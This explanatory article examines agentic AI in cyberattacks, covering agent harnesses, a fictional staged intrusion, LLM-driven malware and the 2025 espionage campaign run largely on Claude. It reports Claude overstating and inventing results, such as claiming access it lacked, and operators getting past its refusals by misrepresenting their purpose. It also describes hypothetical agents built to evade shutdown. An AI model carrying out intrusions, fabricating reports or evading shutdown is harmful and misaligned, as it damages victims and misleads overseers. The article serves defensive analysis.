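# Agentic AI as a Cyber Threat

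## What makes an attacking program an agent

An agentic cyberattack is a break-in to computer systems in which an artificial intelligence (AI) is given a goal, then plans and carries out the steps itself. The AI is usually a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. On its own, the model only produces text, but it can act on a network when connected to software that can run programs, log in to machines and read the results.

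Attackers have automated parts of their work for decades. Programs that scan the internet for vulnerable computers, guess passwords or copy themselves from one computer to another can run without a person operating them. These programs follow a plan that their author wrote beforehand, whereas an agent makes its plan during the attack and changes it when something fails.

Official and commercial writing uses the word "agentic" loosely. The Congressional Research Service's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence and Cyberattacks* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress, equates it with "autonomous" and borrows a broad definition from IBM, a system that can accomplish a specific goal with limited supervision. The software developer Simon Willison defines an agent more narrowly, as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal", and the loop is the part that matters for an attack.

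### The loop and the harness

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) describes a loop in which an agent plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts, and repeats until it has finished or needs to ask a person something. A chatbot, by contrast, answers and then waits for the next question.

The company's technical guide, Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, gives the mechanics:

1. The model receives the objective, a description of the tools available and the history of the session so far.
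2. It replies with text, with a request to use a tool, or with both.
3. The surrounding software runs the tool and adds the output to the history.
4. The model reads the longer history and replies again.

Each round of the loop is called a turn, and the loop ends when the model replies without requesting a tool. A simple question may take one or two turns, while a complicated job can take dozens of tool requests, with the model changing its approach as results arrive.

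The software around the model is called the harness. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) lists its parts as the loop, the tools, the guardrails and context management, which means choosing what the model sees at each turn. A harness can also start sub-agents, which are further copies of the model that each work on part of the task. It can require a person's approval for some actions, and it can stop the loop after a set number of turns or amount of spending. Anthropic's developer kit sets no turn or spending limit by default.

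Whoever builds the harness decides much of what an agent can do and how often it must stop for approval. A model that cannot reach a company's network from an ordinary chat window can do so in a harness with network tools and no approval step.

These systems routinely replan after a setback. Anthropic gives the example of an agent filing receipts from a business trip when the expense system rejects a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly limit. Finding that it doesn't have the limit, the agent offers to look up the company's policy before trying again. The technical guide notes that when the harness refuses a tool request, Claude typically tries a different approach or reports that it cannot continue. This behaviour is useful in an office, but an attacker gets it too when a firewall blocks the agent.

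### A fictional intrusion, stage by stage

Investigators usually divide an intrusion into stages: reconnaissance, initial access, gaining privileges, lateral movement (going from the first compromised machine to others in the same network), and finally theft or damage. This list is enough to follow a case. ATT&CK, the standard catalogue of attackers' methods, divides the work more finely, and its publisher, MITRE, keeps revising the divisions. In April 2026, MITRE's *Updates* (2026) split evading defences into two tactics, staying unseen and impairing the defences. The October edition added techniques that use AI.

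Suppose that an attacker gives an agent one instruction: obtain the customer contracts of Tarn Freight, an invented haulage company.

The agent starts with reconnaissance, looking at what the company exposes to the internet. It finds a public website, a login page for remote staff, and an old server for exchanging files with customers. None of them holds the contracts, so they must be somewhere inside the network. Getting onto any internal machine becomes the agent's first sub-goal, an intermediate result that nobody asked for but that the objective depends on.

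The agent tries to gain initial access through the file-exchange server, whose software has a publicly known flaw. It uses an exploit, which is code or input that turns such a flaw into unauthorised access. The attempt fails, and the server's response shows that Tarn Freight has installed the fix. The agent gives up on the server and returns to the information it has collected. It finds that an employee named on the website also appears in an old password leak from an unrelated service, and the leaked password still works on the staff login page.

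The account belongs to a dispatcher, who doesn't have permission to read the contracts on the finance department's server. The agent therefore sets a new sub-goal of finding an account with wider access. In a shared folder, it finds a maintenance file where someone left the password for the company's backup service.

The agent then tries to move laterally to the finance server, but a firewall blocks the connection. It tries from a second machine, and the firewall blocks that too. It knows from the maintenance file that the backup service copies every server each night, so the backup machine must also hold the contracts, and it already has the password. It gives up on the finance server, which had seemed essential, because its objective never depended on that machine.

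In the last stage, the agent copies the contracts out, opens a few to check that they match the instruction, and reports that it has finished.

The attacker supplied one sentence, and the agent did everything else. It changed its plan twice, first after encountering the patched server and again after encountering the firewall. Adaptation means changing a plan in this way, in response to what a target or its defences do.

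### Worms and chatbots

A worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, can be much faster than this without being an agent. The Morris worm of November 1988 followed fixed rules and infected several thousand computers within a day, around a tenth of those then on the internet. At Tarn Freight, a worm built around the flaw in the file-exchange server would have failed because the flaw had been fixed, then moved on to the next address. Its author could have given it other ways in, but only before releasing it. No rule in it would have connected a note about nightly backups with the location of some contracts.

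*Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) uses an example from robotics to distinguish automation from autonomy. An assembly-line robot that makes the same weld thousands of times is automated, because it carries out a predefined task without help. An autonomous system has to adapt its actions to situations that its designers never programmed. Operating in complex surroundings does not by itself make a system autonomous, since automation can also handle a good deal of complexity.

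A chatbot that advises a human attacker differs from an agent in another way, because it relies on a person to act. If the attacker described the firewall's response, the chatbot might well suggest the backup machine, and its reasoning could be just as good as the agent's. But the attacker has to read each suggestion, carry it out and type in the result before the chatbot can make the next one. The attack therefore goes at that person's pace and stops when they sleep, and one person can attend to only a few intrusions at a time.

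### Persistence, lasting access and speed

Incident reports use "persistence" in two senses. In ordinary English it means continuing towards an objective despite failures and obstacles. Security specialists use it to mean keeping access to a compromised system. MITRE's *Persistence* defines it as the techniques that maintain an attacker's access across restarts, changed passwords and other interruptions, such as adding code that runs whenever the machine starts. "Lasting access" is a clearer name for this second sense.

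An attacker can be persistent without having lasting access, or the reverse. The Tarn Freight agent was persistent, but it left nothing behind, and changing a password would have shut it out. A spy who plants a hidden way back into a network and then does nothing for a year has lasting access without having persisted against any obstacle.

British officials have remarked on the persistence, in the ordinary sense of the word, of AI attacks. In *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, Martin (2026) reports the National Cyber Security Centre's (NCSC) finding that attackers using agent software search more exhaustively than those without it, work faster and learn immediately from their failures, at low cost. The NCSC described an attacker that "never needs a break and never gets tired of asking". It also found the activity noisy and therefore easy to detect, but warned that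 future tools might be built more for stealth.

"Machine speed" means faster than people can follow, and there are three ways to measure it.

- Rate of actions: how many requests or commands the attacker issues per second or per minute. Logs show this directly, but it is poor evidence of an agent, because a simple password-guessing script can outpace any language model.
- Time from entry to objective: how long the attacker needs after reaching the first machine. Security companies' reports from 2025 give a baseline from before agents were common. Intruders took about 48 minutes on average to move from the first machine to a second, and about three days to get data out.
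- Time from patch to exploit: how long it takes, once a vendor has released a fix, before somebody has a working attack on machines that lack it.

A zero-day is a flaw that its vendor does not yet know about. An n-day is a flaw that the vendor has already disclosed or patched, but that remains on machines whose owners have not updated them. Publishing a patch also reveals information about the flaw, because anyone can compare the old code with the new. In its assessment of the threat up to 2027, the NCSC judged that AI tools would "almost certainly" make attackers better at exploiting known flaws, and so increase the volume of attacks on unpatched systems.

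An agent may issue thousands of requests an hour and still take a week to reach its objective, if most of the requests lead nowhere or if it spends nights waiting for somebody's approval. The speed of individual steps therefore doesn't show how long the whole attack takes. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense* quotes the NCSC as saying in July 2026 that reconnaissance and the discovery of flaws, which once took weeks, can now take minutes. These are only parts of an attack, and the remark gives no time for a complete intrusion.

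### From assistance to unattended operation

Attacking programs range from chatbots that advise a person to agents that need no person. Mayoral-Vilches adapted the levels of driving automation to security work. Level 0, where a specialist uses no tools, hardly exists in practice, since even a text editor is a tool. The other levels are as follows.

| Level | What the software does | What people do |
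|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual tools | Carries out single commands | Make every decision |
| 2. AI-assisted | Suggests a strategy and writes code | Supervise and execute every action |
| 3. Semi-automated | Runs complete attack sequences in well-defined situations | Take over in unusual cases and check results |
| 4. Cybersecurity AI | Handles the whole job, from planning to proposed repairs, within a limited domain | Oversee it and rarely step in |
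| 5. Autonomous | Handles every task in all conditions | Nothing |

Mayoral-Vilches applies the top level, level 5, strictly. A system does not qualify if a person can veto its work at any point, even by reviewing it afterwards, because that person is then part of the decision. The article's main example is XBOW, an automated security tester that reached the top of a leaderboard at HackerOne, a service through which companies reward people who report flaws. XBOW's makers advertised it as needing no human input, but their own security team reviewed its roughly 1,060 reports before submitting them.

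This rule is sensible for a buyer deciding how far to trust a product, but it fits criminals less well. A gang member who glances at a screen twice a day and could in principle stop the agent has a veto, but that gives the victim no extra time. An attack slows down when it has a human in the loop in the stricter sense, meaning a person who must decide or approve something before it continues. The scale also counts proposing repairs among the skills of level 4, and an attacker has no use for that. Mayoral-Vilches' statement that no level 5 system existed dates from June 2025, before most of the incidents that now test it.

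Any single scale of autonomy is a simplification. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) separates at least five dimensions: how long a task lasts, how many kinds of action the system can take, how open its environment is, how much authority people have delegated to it, and whether it can create sub-agents. An agent that scans the internet unattended for a month, with no permission to break in anywhere, scores high on task length and low on delegated authority. The word "agent" also has more than one sense. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reserves it for full autonomy, the top of a general scale that rises from tool through consultant, collaborator and expert, but acknowledges that most of what people call agents fall short of that level. In the everyday technical sense, an agent is a model running tools in a loop, and it can work under close supervision or none.

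The term "highly autonomous cyber-capable agent" (HACCA), in use since 2026, describes the far end of the range. A HACCA would be an AI system able to start and sustain an entire cyber operation without human supervision. It would also have to match roughly what ten experienced hackers can do in several months with up to $1 million, which is the level of an organised ransomware gang. This is the middle of five categories on a scale from the American research institute RAND, which runs from an amateur with $1,000 and a few days to a leading state that can put 1,000 people and $1 billion into one operation.

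A HACCA would need two sets of capabilities:

- operational capabilities: setting up and running its own infrastructure, obtaining money and computing power, coordinating many copies of itself, and evading attempts to shut it down;
- offensive cyber capabilities: carrying out multi-stage attacks on well-defended networks over weeks or longer, while staying hidden and keeping lasting access to several machines.

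The Tarn Freight agent has a modest share of the offensive skills and none of the operational ones. Someone else pays for its model, rents its servers, and can switch it off. These dependencies help defenders, because payments and rented accounts leave traces and other companies can block them. A system with both sets of skills could keep operating after its operators lost control of it, and would then be an attacker in its own right.

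No public evidence shows that such a system exists. A rough projection from early 2026 put its arrival at 2028 to 2030, assuming the length of tasks AI can complete would keep doubling every seven or eight months. Existing systems already fit less demanding descriptions. In *Detecting Offensive Cyber Agents*, Kraprayoon, Staes-Polet and colleagues state that AI agents can now orchestrate cyberattacks.

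### Why recovery from error matters

An attacker that can work unattended differs from a clever assistant largely in how reliably it completes long sequences of steps, because the chance of failure grows with each step. Suppose an intrusion takes twenty steps, all of which must succeed, and the agent gets each one right 90% of the time. Its chance of completing the intrusion is 0.9^20, or about 12%, so an agent that looks reliable at each step would still fail about seven times in eight.

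If the model can retry each failed step once, a step fails only when both attempts fail, which happens 10% of 10% of the time, or 1%. The chance of completing all 20 steps is then 0.99^20, or about 82%. The gain comes only from the model's ability to detect a failure and try again, because each attempt still succeeds 90% of the time.

That figure rests on three assumptions:

- the agent notices every failure;
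- the retry is independent, so that a failed first attempt says nothing about the second;
- nobody reacts to the failures.

Real intrusions break all three. Relaxing them one at a time shows how much each is worth.

| Conditions | Success per step | Success over 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt only | 90% | 12% |
| One independent retry | 99% | 82% |
| One retry, but the agent misses half of its failures | 94.5% | 32% |
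| One retry, but half of the failures would recur however often it tried | 94.5% | 32% |
| One retry, but defenders end the attack after one first failure in five | 97.2% | 57% |

An attacking agent that loses track of its place in an operation cannot tell when a step has gone wrong, and this was a real weakness. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026, attributes the limits of autonomous attacks to systems that could not reliably complete long sequences of steps. They issued irrelevant commands, lost track of where they were in the operation, and failed to recover from simple errors without help.

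Adaptation matters more than persistence because some failures recur on every attempt. Retrying the patched server at Tarn Freight would have achieved nothing, but the leaked password offered a real second chance because it did not depend on the same flaw. Each failed attempt may also alert defenders who can respond, so the noise that the NCSC describes is a real disadvantage for the attacker.

Longer operations are less likely to succeed. A 99% success rate at each step, which gave 82% overall in the shorter operation, gives only 37% over a hundred steps. A second independent retry at each step would raise that to about 90%. Measurements of ordinary software work also show that agents do worse on longer tasks. Early in 2026, the evaluation group METR found that the best agents succeeded half the time on tasks that take a professional about six and a half hours. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 could reach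 an 80% success rate only on tasks that take a professional up to 55 minutes. Attackers who want one particular set of files can't accept the low success rate that a criminal attacking a thousand companies can.

### Five questions for an incident

A victim's logs seldom show directly whether an attack involved an agent, let alone how independently the agent acted. Five questions help distinguish between incidents.

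1. Who set the objective? Usually it was the attacker, but OpenAI, as Just Security points out, never intended the test agents that broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to attack anyone outside.
2. Who chose the sub-goals? An operator who names the next machine to attack has kept the planning, even if the AI does all the typing.
3. Did the agent adapt? A new route that makes use of something learned from a failure is good evidence. Working down a list in a fixed order is not.
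4. How fast was it, and by which of the three measures?
5. What did people still do? They may have picked the victims, built the harness, rented the servers or sold the data. In the 2025 espionage campaign that ran largely on Claude, they also made the decisions at a few critical points.

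## Malware that asks a language model what to do next

Malware is software made to steal from a computer, damage it or take control of it. In 2025, security companies began to find malware that relies on a language model to write some of its code while it runs. The program sends a request to the model, usually over the internet, and carries out whatever the model sends back.

Headlines have called such programs "AI-powered", but in most of them the model decides very little. It writes code to somebody else's specification.

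### What the model decides

Antivirus software recognises known malware partly by its signature, a pattern in the code that stays the same from copy to copy. PROMPTFLUX, which Google's researchers identified in June 2025, is designed to have no such pattern. It prompts Gemini, Google's language model, for code that antivirus software will not recognise, and one version requests a complete rewrite of the program every hour. Gemini's output determines how the new version is written but not what it does.

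Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) classifies PROMPTFLUX as experimental. The malware's author had switched off its update function, and the samples showed no ability to compromise a device or a network.

HONESTCUE, from September 2025, is a downloader, a small program that fetches other malware. Downloaders normally contain the code that does the fetching, so a scanner can find it. HONESTCUE instead requests that code from Gemini and runs it in memory without saving it to disk. The malware's author wrote the request in advance. Gemini was unlikely to refuse it, because plenty of legitimate software also downloads and opens files.

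Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) attributes HONESTCUE to one person or a small group still testing the idea. A single account had uploaded the samples to VirusTotal, a website that checks files with many antivirus programs at once. One of the malware's built-in requests only produced a greeting on the screen.

APT28, a hacking group backed by the Russian government, used PROMPTSTEAL against Ukraine in 2025. It was the first malware Google Threat Intelligence Group had seen query a language model in a live operation. The program poses as an image generator. While the user makes pictures, it requests commands from a model hosted by Hugging Face, runs them without checking them, and sends the results to the attackers. The attackers had already specified that it should collect details of the machine and the documents in certain folders, so the model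 only had to turn those instructions into Windows commands.

PROMPTSPY, Android malware that the security company ESET found in February 2026, gives the model a choice of action. Its main purpose is to let a person watch and control the phone remotely, and it uses Gemini only to keep itself open. Many phones let the user lock an app in the list of recent apps so that the system won't close it. The gesture differs between manufacturers, so a fixed script would fail on many phones.

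PROMPTSPY therefore sends Gemini a description of everything on the screen, including the position of each button and label. Gemini replies with one action, such as a long press at a particular point. The malware performs the action and sends back the new screen, repeating this until Gemini reports that the app is locked. The author instructed Gemini to report success only when the screen showed it.

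It is unclear whether PROMPTSPY ever had victims. ESET had not seen it on any customer's device and thought it might be a proof of concept. But somebody had set up a website to distribute it and a page imitating a bank, apparently to target people in Argentina, which suggests it was more than an experiment.

ESET and Google differ somewhat on how far the design could go. ESET describes the AI as a relatively minor part of the code, with a prompt that the attackers cannot change. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) points out that a separate routine adds the goal to the prompt, and infers that the author meant to give Gemini other tasks on the phone. Both descriptions of the code could be right. But neither company has published a second goal, so Google's phrase "autonomous attack orchestration" overstates what the program is known to do, which is use AI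 to lock one app in a list.

### The PromptLock episode

On 27 August 2025, ESET (2025) announced that it had discovered PromptLock, which it called the first AI-powered ransomware. Ransomware encrypts or steals a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment. ESET had found the program on VirusTotal and knew only that someone in the United States had uploaded it. The company considered it a proof of concept and had not seen it in an attack, but much of the coverage presented it as malware already in circulation.

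Researchers at New York University (NYU) created PromptLock. CyberScoop's *NYU team behind AI-powered malware dubbed ‘PromptLock’* reports that they had uploaded their prototype to VirusTotal during final testing, and ESET found it without knowing its origin. On 3 September, ESET (2025) acknowledged the academic prototype but still described the samples as the first known AI-powered ransomware. According to NYU Tandon's *The crazy, true story behind the first AI-powered ransomware*, the program does not work outside the laboratory.

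A file on VirusTotal is weak evidence of an attack, since researchers and security testers upload files there too. In *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026*, McBroom (2026) examined 405 AI-related samples for the security company Palo Alto Networks. Only 12 had turned up on machines running the company's protection software.

The prototype was serious research all the same. Raz, Udeshi and colleagues (2025), in *Ransomware 3.0*, built a program that contained written requests to a model in place of ready-made attack code. They assumed that it was already running on the victim's machine with an ordinary user's rights. It then worked through four phases in a fixed order:

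1. Reconnaissance: the model wrote code to identify the machine and list its files.
2. Leverage: it picked out the files most likely to be sensitive, and wrote code to read them.
3. Launch: it chose between stealing, encrypting and destroying those files, and wrote the code to do so.
4. Notification: it wrote a ransom note to the victim.

After most pieces of code had run, the model checked the output and supplied corrections if something had failed.

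The team tried two open-weight OpenAI models, one with 20 billion parameters and one with 120 billion. The targets were a personal computer, a company server and an industrial controller. For each target, the team prepared ten sets of 200 to 500 files, with ten sensitive files scattered among the rest.

| Result | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive files identified, on average | 63% | 69% |
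| Runs in which it extracted the files' contents, by type of machine | 90–100% | 10–40% |
| Selected files that the attack then reached | 90% | 96% |
| Encryption code that followed the specification | 1 run in 8 | Every run |

The larger model did badly at extracting contents because it often refused, citing its policy on private data. Both models almost always matched the attack to the machine: theft for the personal computer, encryption for the server and destruction for the controller. No two runs produced identical code. A complete run would have cost about $0.70 at OpenAI's prices for GPT-5.

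Models that anyone could download in 2025 were therefore able to fill in the steps of a ransomware attack on a single machine without human help. The experiment did not test whether they could reach the machine, gain wider privileges, move to another machine or evade security software.

### Writing code and pursuing an objective

A person set the objective of each of these programs. It is harder to say who chose the sub-goals, but one test is whether the program's author could have written the model's answer in advance. HONESTCUE's author could have kept the missing code on an ordinary server without changing the attack. Any competent programmer could have written PROMPTSTEAL's commands. PROMPTFLUX keeps needing new disguised copies, which malware authors were producing with conventional software long before language models existed.

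A model can write the code for one step of an attack without any indication of the step's purpose, and HONESTCUE depends on Gemini having no such indication. To pursue an objective, a model has to assess how far the attack has progressed and choose the next step accordingly.

PromptLock does some of this, since nobody could have known beforehand which files a machine would hold or which were worth taking. But the order of its phases never changes. In one run that Raz and colleagues recorded in detail, the larger model refused to extract the contents of the files it had selected. The program repeated the request for about 12 seconds without trying another way to read the files, then encrypted them anyway and left a ransom note without personal details. At Tarn Freight, PromptLock would have stolen or encrypted whatever was on the dispatcher's computer. It would not have reached the contracts,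 which were on other machines, because none of its phases involves leaving the first one.

PROMPTSPY comes closest to pursuing an objective, though a very small one. As in an agent's loop, Gemini receives the result of each action before choosing the next. On an unfamiliar phone it has to work out how to navigate the menus, which takes a small degree of adaptation. PromptLock covers much more of an attack, but its developers fixed the order of the steps in advance.

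Calling a model doesn't make malware especially fast. In the recorded run, PromptLock began encrypting about 75 seconds after it started. That is far less than the three days intruders typically needed to get data out, but PromptLock started on the machine that held the files. The time from patch to exploit doesn't apply because none of these programs uses a model to find or exploit a software flaw.

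People still chose the targets, disguised the programs as something users would want and ran the servers that received the data. PROMPTSPY's operators would also have had to control the phone themselves once the app was installed.

The espionage campaign that ran largely on Claude had already taken place by February 2026, when Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that criminals and governments were increasingly interested in agents but that it had no evidence of anyone using them in attacks. By May, Google had seen a suspected Chinese group use agent tools against a Japanese technology firm.

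### Cutting off the model

Malware that relies on a remote model sends every request through an account that the model's provider can study and close. Google disabled the accounts and other assets behind PROMPTFLUX and, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group, used what it had learned to make Gemini better at refusing such requests. Organizations can also block access from their networks to AI services that nobody there uses.

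Malware that sends stolen documents to a model gives defenders another chance to detect it. *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* (2026) points out that *Ransomware 3.0* and several other kinds of AI malware need a model to analyse what they find. A company could hide markers in its documents for the model's provider to recognise, but this works only if the documents go to a provider that checks for them.

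Attackers can get around account closures. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group, PROMPTSPY's operators can send new access keys to infected phones. APT28 probably used stolen keys for PROMPTSTEAL, in which case the account the provider closes belongs to another victim.

Attackers can also avoid the provider by running an open-weight model, as the NYU team did, so that no company can suspend their account or read their requests. But the smaller of the team's two models takes up about 14 gigabytes and the larger about 65, far too much to install unnoticed on most victims' computers. The team ran them on a separate server with two powerful graphics processors. A criminal could do the same, but the malware would have to contact that server, and defenders could block its address as they do with other servers that control malware.

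Splunk's *PromptLock PoC Ransomware* treats the model's size as a hint that PromptLock was research, and suggests that attackers would find it more practical to use models already installed on victims' machines. QUIETVAULT, a program used in real attacks to steal software developers' access keys, does something similar by using AI tools it finds on the infected computer to search for more secrets.

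Smaller models are easier to hide but make more mistakes. Most of the faulty encryption in the NYU tests was reversible with some extra work, but an occasional error could have destroyed the files permanently, leaving a gang with little to offer in return for a ransom. *From Billion-Scale to Million-Scale Language Models* (2026) examines models small enough to embed in the malware, a possibility it finds earlier research had neglected. Many criminals still prefer commercial services. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that Xanthorox, an underground toolkit advertised as a private, self-hosted AI, ran on commercial models, including Gemini.

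Wherever the model runs, the code it writes still has to act on the victim's machine, where security software can monitor it. McBroom found that ordinary behavioural detection stops AI-enabled malware the same way it stops other malware, because AI changes how the code is written but not how it runs. Palo Alto Networks sells such detection. The NYU results are less reassuring, because no major antivirus program flagged the prototype on VirusTotal and the recorded run showed none of the heavy disk activity typical of ransomware.

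The two findings are compatible. The uploaded file contained no finished attack code for a scan to detect, and the attack was hard to notice largely because it encrypted only nine files. Raz and colleagues recommend monitoring access to sensitive files and planting decoys among them, which would catch a program that targets valuable files directly.

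## An espionage campaign run largely by Claude in 2025

PromptLock never left the machine it started on, but in September 2025 a group of spies was using Claude to break into company and government networks, move between machines and sort through stolen data. Anthropic published the main account, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, on 13 November 2025. Anthropic calls the attackers GTG-1002 and believes that the Chinese state sponsored them.

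The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Most of the attempts failed. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions, and The Wall Street Journal's *Chinese Hackers Used Anthropic's AI to Automate Cyberattacks* (2025) reports up to four. Some coverage confused targets with victims. CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* is otherwise careful, but it opens by saying that the group breached at least 30 organisations.

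Anthropic did not name the victims. It told The Wall Street Journal that the hackers had not breached the US government, but would not say whether they had tried. At a congressional hearing in December 2025, one member described the campaign as an attack on American organisations. The transcript, the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), includes written testimony from Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that studies dangerous capabilities. Graham listed the targets only as foreign governments and global companies.

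### The case for a Chinese group

Anthropic expressed "high confidence" in the attribution but gave no reasons at first, as The Record pointed out. Graham and Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence, supplied some later:

- the group hid its activity behind a sophisticated private network, and its infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored hackers;
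- the targets matched the likely interests of China's Ministry of State Security;
- the operators mostly worked from nine to six, stopped for lunch, took weekends off and appeared to do nothing on a Chinese holiday.

The working hours are weak evidence, because other people keep similar hours and a careful group could imitate them. The overlap in infrastructure is probably the strongest evidence, but outsiders cannot check it. Klein told CyberScoop that there was more Anthropic could not disclose. A spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington replied that tracing cyberattacks is complex and accused the United States of smearing China.

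Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that a Chinese state group would use Claude when it could have used a private model and a large American provider was likely to detect it. She suggested that the group wanted the publicity, as a message to Washington. Graham thought the attackers probably chose Claude because it was good at coding and at working as an agent. His explanation seems more likely, since the group tried hard to hide.

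### Building the harness

The operators built a harness around Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for having Claude write and run programs. They connected it to freely available security-testing software, such as network scanners and password crackers, through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for giving models access to tools. The harness split each attack into tasks for sub-agents, recorded their progress and combined their results. It could work on several targets at once.

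Klein told CyberScoop that people built this system and that doing so was the hardest part of the operation. Once it existed, an operator could enter a target and start the attack by clicking a button.

Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such work, so the operators misrepresented their purpose. They also spread their activity over many accounts. Within two weeks of the first offensive activity that the company could confirm, Anthropic's automated monitoring flagged the campaign and prompted a human investigation. Over the next ten days, Anthropic closed the accounts as it found them and notified the affected organisations.

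### What people and Claude did at each stage

People chose the target organisations with almost no involvement from Claude, and nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that Claude added any.

Claude then carried out reconnaissance with little guidance. It catalogued the systems each target exposed to the internet, studied how users logged in and looked for possible weaknesses, keeping a separate record for each target. According to Klein, it then returned a list of its findings, which a person reviewed before Claude began testing for ways in.

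In Anthropic's example of how the group gained initial access, Claude found a flaw that let an outsider make the target's server send requests on the outsider's behalf. Claude researched the flaw, wrote an exploit, confirmed that it worked and produced a report. A person read the report and approved the attack. Claude then used the exploit to enter the network and began exploring it. Claude had apparently tested the exploit on the target's own system, so the approval came after the first hostile contact.

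Inside a network, Claude collected passwords and other credentials from configuration files and internal services. It tried them on other machines and worked out what each credential gave access to. In one of the successful intrusions, it mapped the whole internal network and picked out the most valuable systems, including databases.

Anthropic's report is unclear about how closely people controlled this lateral movement. According to one passage, the operators authorised the use of stolen credentials to move through the network. According to another, they only reviewed the credentials and approved access to particularly sensitive systems, which would mean that Claude moved between most machines without asking them.

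Claude had the most freedom when stealing data. In Anthropic's second example, Claude logged in to a database with stolen credentials, extracted account details and password hashes (scrambled versions of passwords), and identified the accounts with the widest privileges. It created a new account to give the group lasting access. It then downloaded the results, sorted them by their value as intelligence and wrote a summary. A person reviewed the work only after these steps, and approved what the group would finally take.

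Throughout the campaign, Claude kept structured notes on the systems, credentials and data it had found. The notes let the operators resume an attack after a break of several days without reconstructing what had happened. They also made it easier to pass work to other people, and Anthropic found signs that the group handed its lasting access to other teams.

### What "80 to 90 percent" counts

Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work, a figure that several news reports repeated. The company has described what the figure measures in several ways, including "tactical work", "total effort" and "the campaign". According to Graham's written testimony to the House Committee on Homeland Security, which gives the clearest description, Claude automated about 80–90% of the campaign's tasks, and people reviewed its output and directed it in the other 10–20%.

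Anthropic based the estimate on the pace of the operation, the volume of requests and patterns of activity, but did not publish a list of tasks or a method of counting them. The shorter web version of Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) refers to perhaps four to six critical decision points in each hacking campaign. Claude made thousands of requests, so if the estimate counted requests and approvals equally, the human share would be well under 1%.

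Working time doesn't quite give the published figure either. Anthropic's two examples include rough durations, from which the operator's share follows.

| Example | Claude's time | Operator's time | Operator's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting a flaw | 1–4 hours | 2–10 minutes | 1–14% |
| Extracting a database | 2–6 hours | 5–20 minutes | 1–14% |

The estimate is therefore best read as an informed judgement of how much labour Claude replaced once an attack was under way. Graham described the human share as reviewing and directing, so the estimate seems to leave out building the harness, which Klein called the hardest part. Including that work would lower Claude's share, though nobody outside the group knows by how much.

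Doing a small share of the work is also different from making a small share of the decisions. Graham compared the arrangement to one operator managing a team of ten. That manager is 9% of the workforce but can stop the project by refusing to let it begin. The operators of GTG-1002 had the same power. If they had refused to proceed after reconnaissance, the break-in and everything that depended on it would not have happened.

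Claude's share of the work would be even larger if measured by the number of decisions rather than by effort. It chose which services to examine, which passwords to try and which records looked valuable, probably making hundreds of these choices for each approval that a person gave. But most of them mattered little individually. People made the few large decisions: whom to attack, whether to break in, how far to use stolen credentials and what to take.

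The operators checked some of Claude's work before approving it. Klein told The Wall Street Journal that their messages ranged from "Yes, continue" to "Oh, that doesn't look right, Claude, are you sure?" An operator who asks the second question can catch a mistake before later steps depend on it.

These details are hard to reconcile with Anthropic's boldest description of the case, a cyberattack "largely executed without human intervention at scale". Klein more cautiously told CyberScoop that the operation was "not fully automatic or fully agentic". The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025) used the label "AI-Assisted, Partially Autonomous", which fits the evidence better.

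### Overstated and invented findings

The operators had good reason to check Claude's results. Anthropic found that Claude frequently overstated them and occasionally made them up. It reported credentials that didn't work and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. According to Klein, it sometimes claimed to have entered an internal system when it had not.

These errors are especially damaging in a long operation, because an agent doesn't retry a failed step that it has counted as a success. A person who questions doubtful results can catch some of the errors, but that takes time. Graham testified that having to validate every claimed result made the campaign less effective.

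Anthropic called Claude's errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* reached a similar conclusion about the period. Anthropic did not publish an error rate, so it is impossible to tell whether the operators were correcting an occasional mistake or keeping most of the intrusions from failing.

### The dispute over the evidence

Many security researchers doubted the report when it came out. Their main complaint was that it contained no indicators of compromise, which are traces of an attack, such as network addresses and file fingerprints, that other organisations can look for in their own systems. Security companies normally publish these when they describe a new campaign. One consultant quoted in The Stack summed up the report as "90% Flex 10% Value". BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt*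 (2025) adds that Anthropic did not answer its requests for technical information.

Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research laboratories and other organisations it had agreements with. That would have helped those organisations, but it left everyone else unable to look for the attackers or check Anthropic's account.

Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but asked which tasks the AI had really accelerated, how often people had to intervene and how reliable the output was. Graham answered some of this in testimony a month later, explaining what the 80–90% covered and which steps needed approval. His testimony did not include logs, examples of failures or anything else that would let an outsider recalculate the figure.

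Critics also objected that the attackers' tools were ordinary. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, pointed out that existing products already detect the techniques in the report. Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) compares Claude's role to that of Metasploit, a widely used collection of hacking tools that made attacks more convenient without making hackers much more capable.

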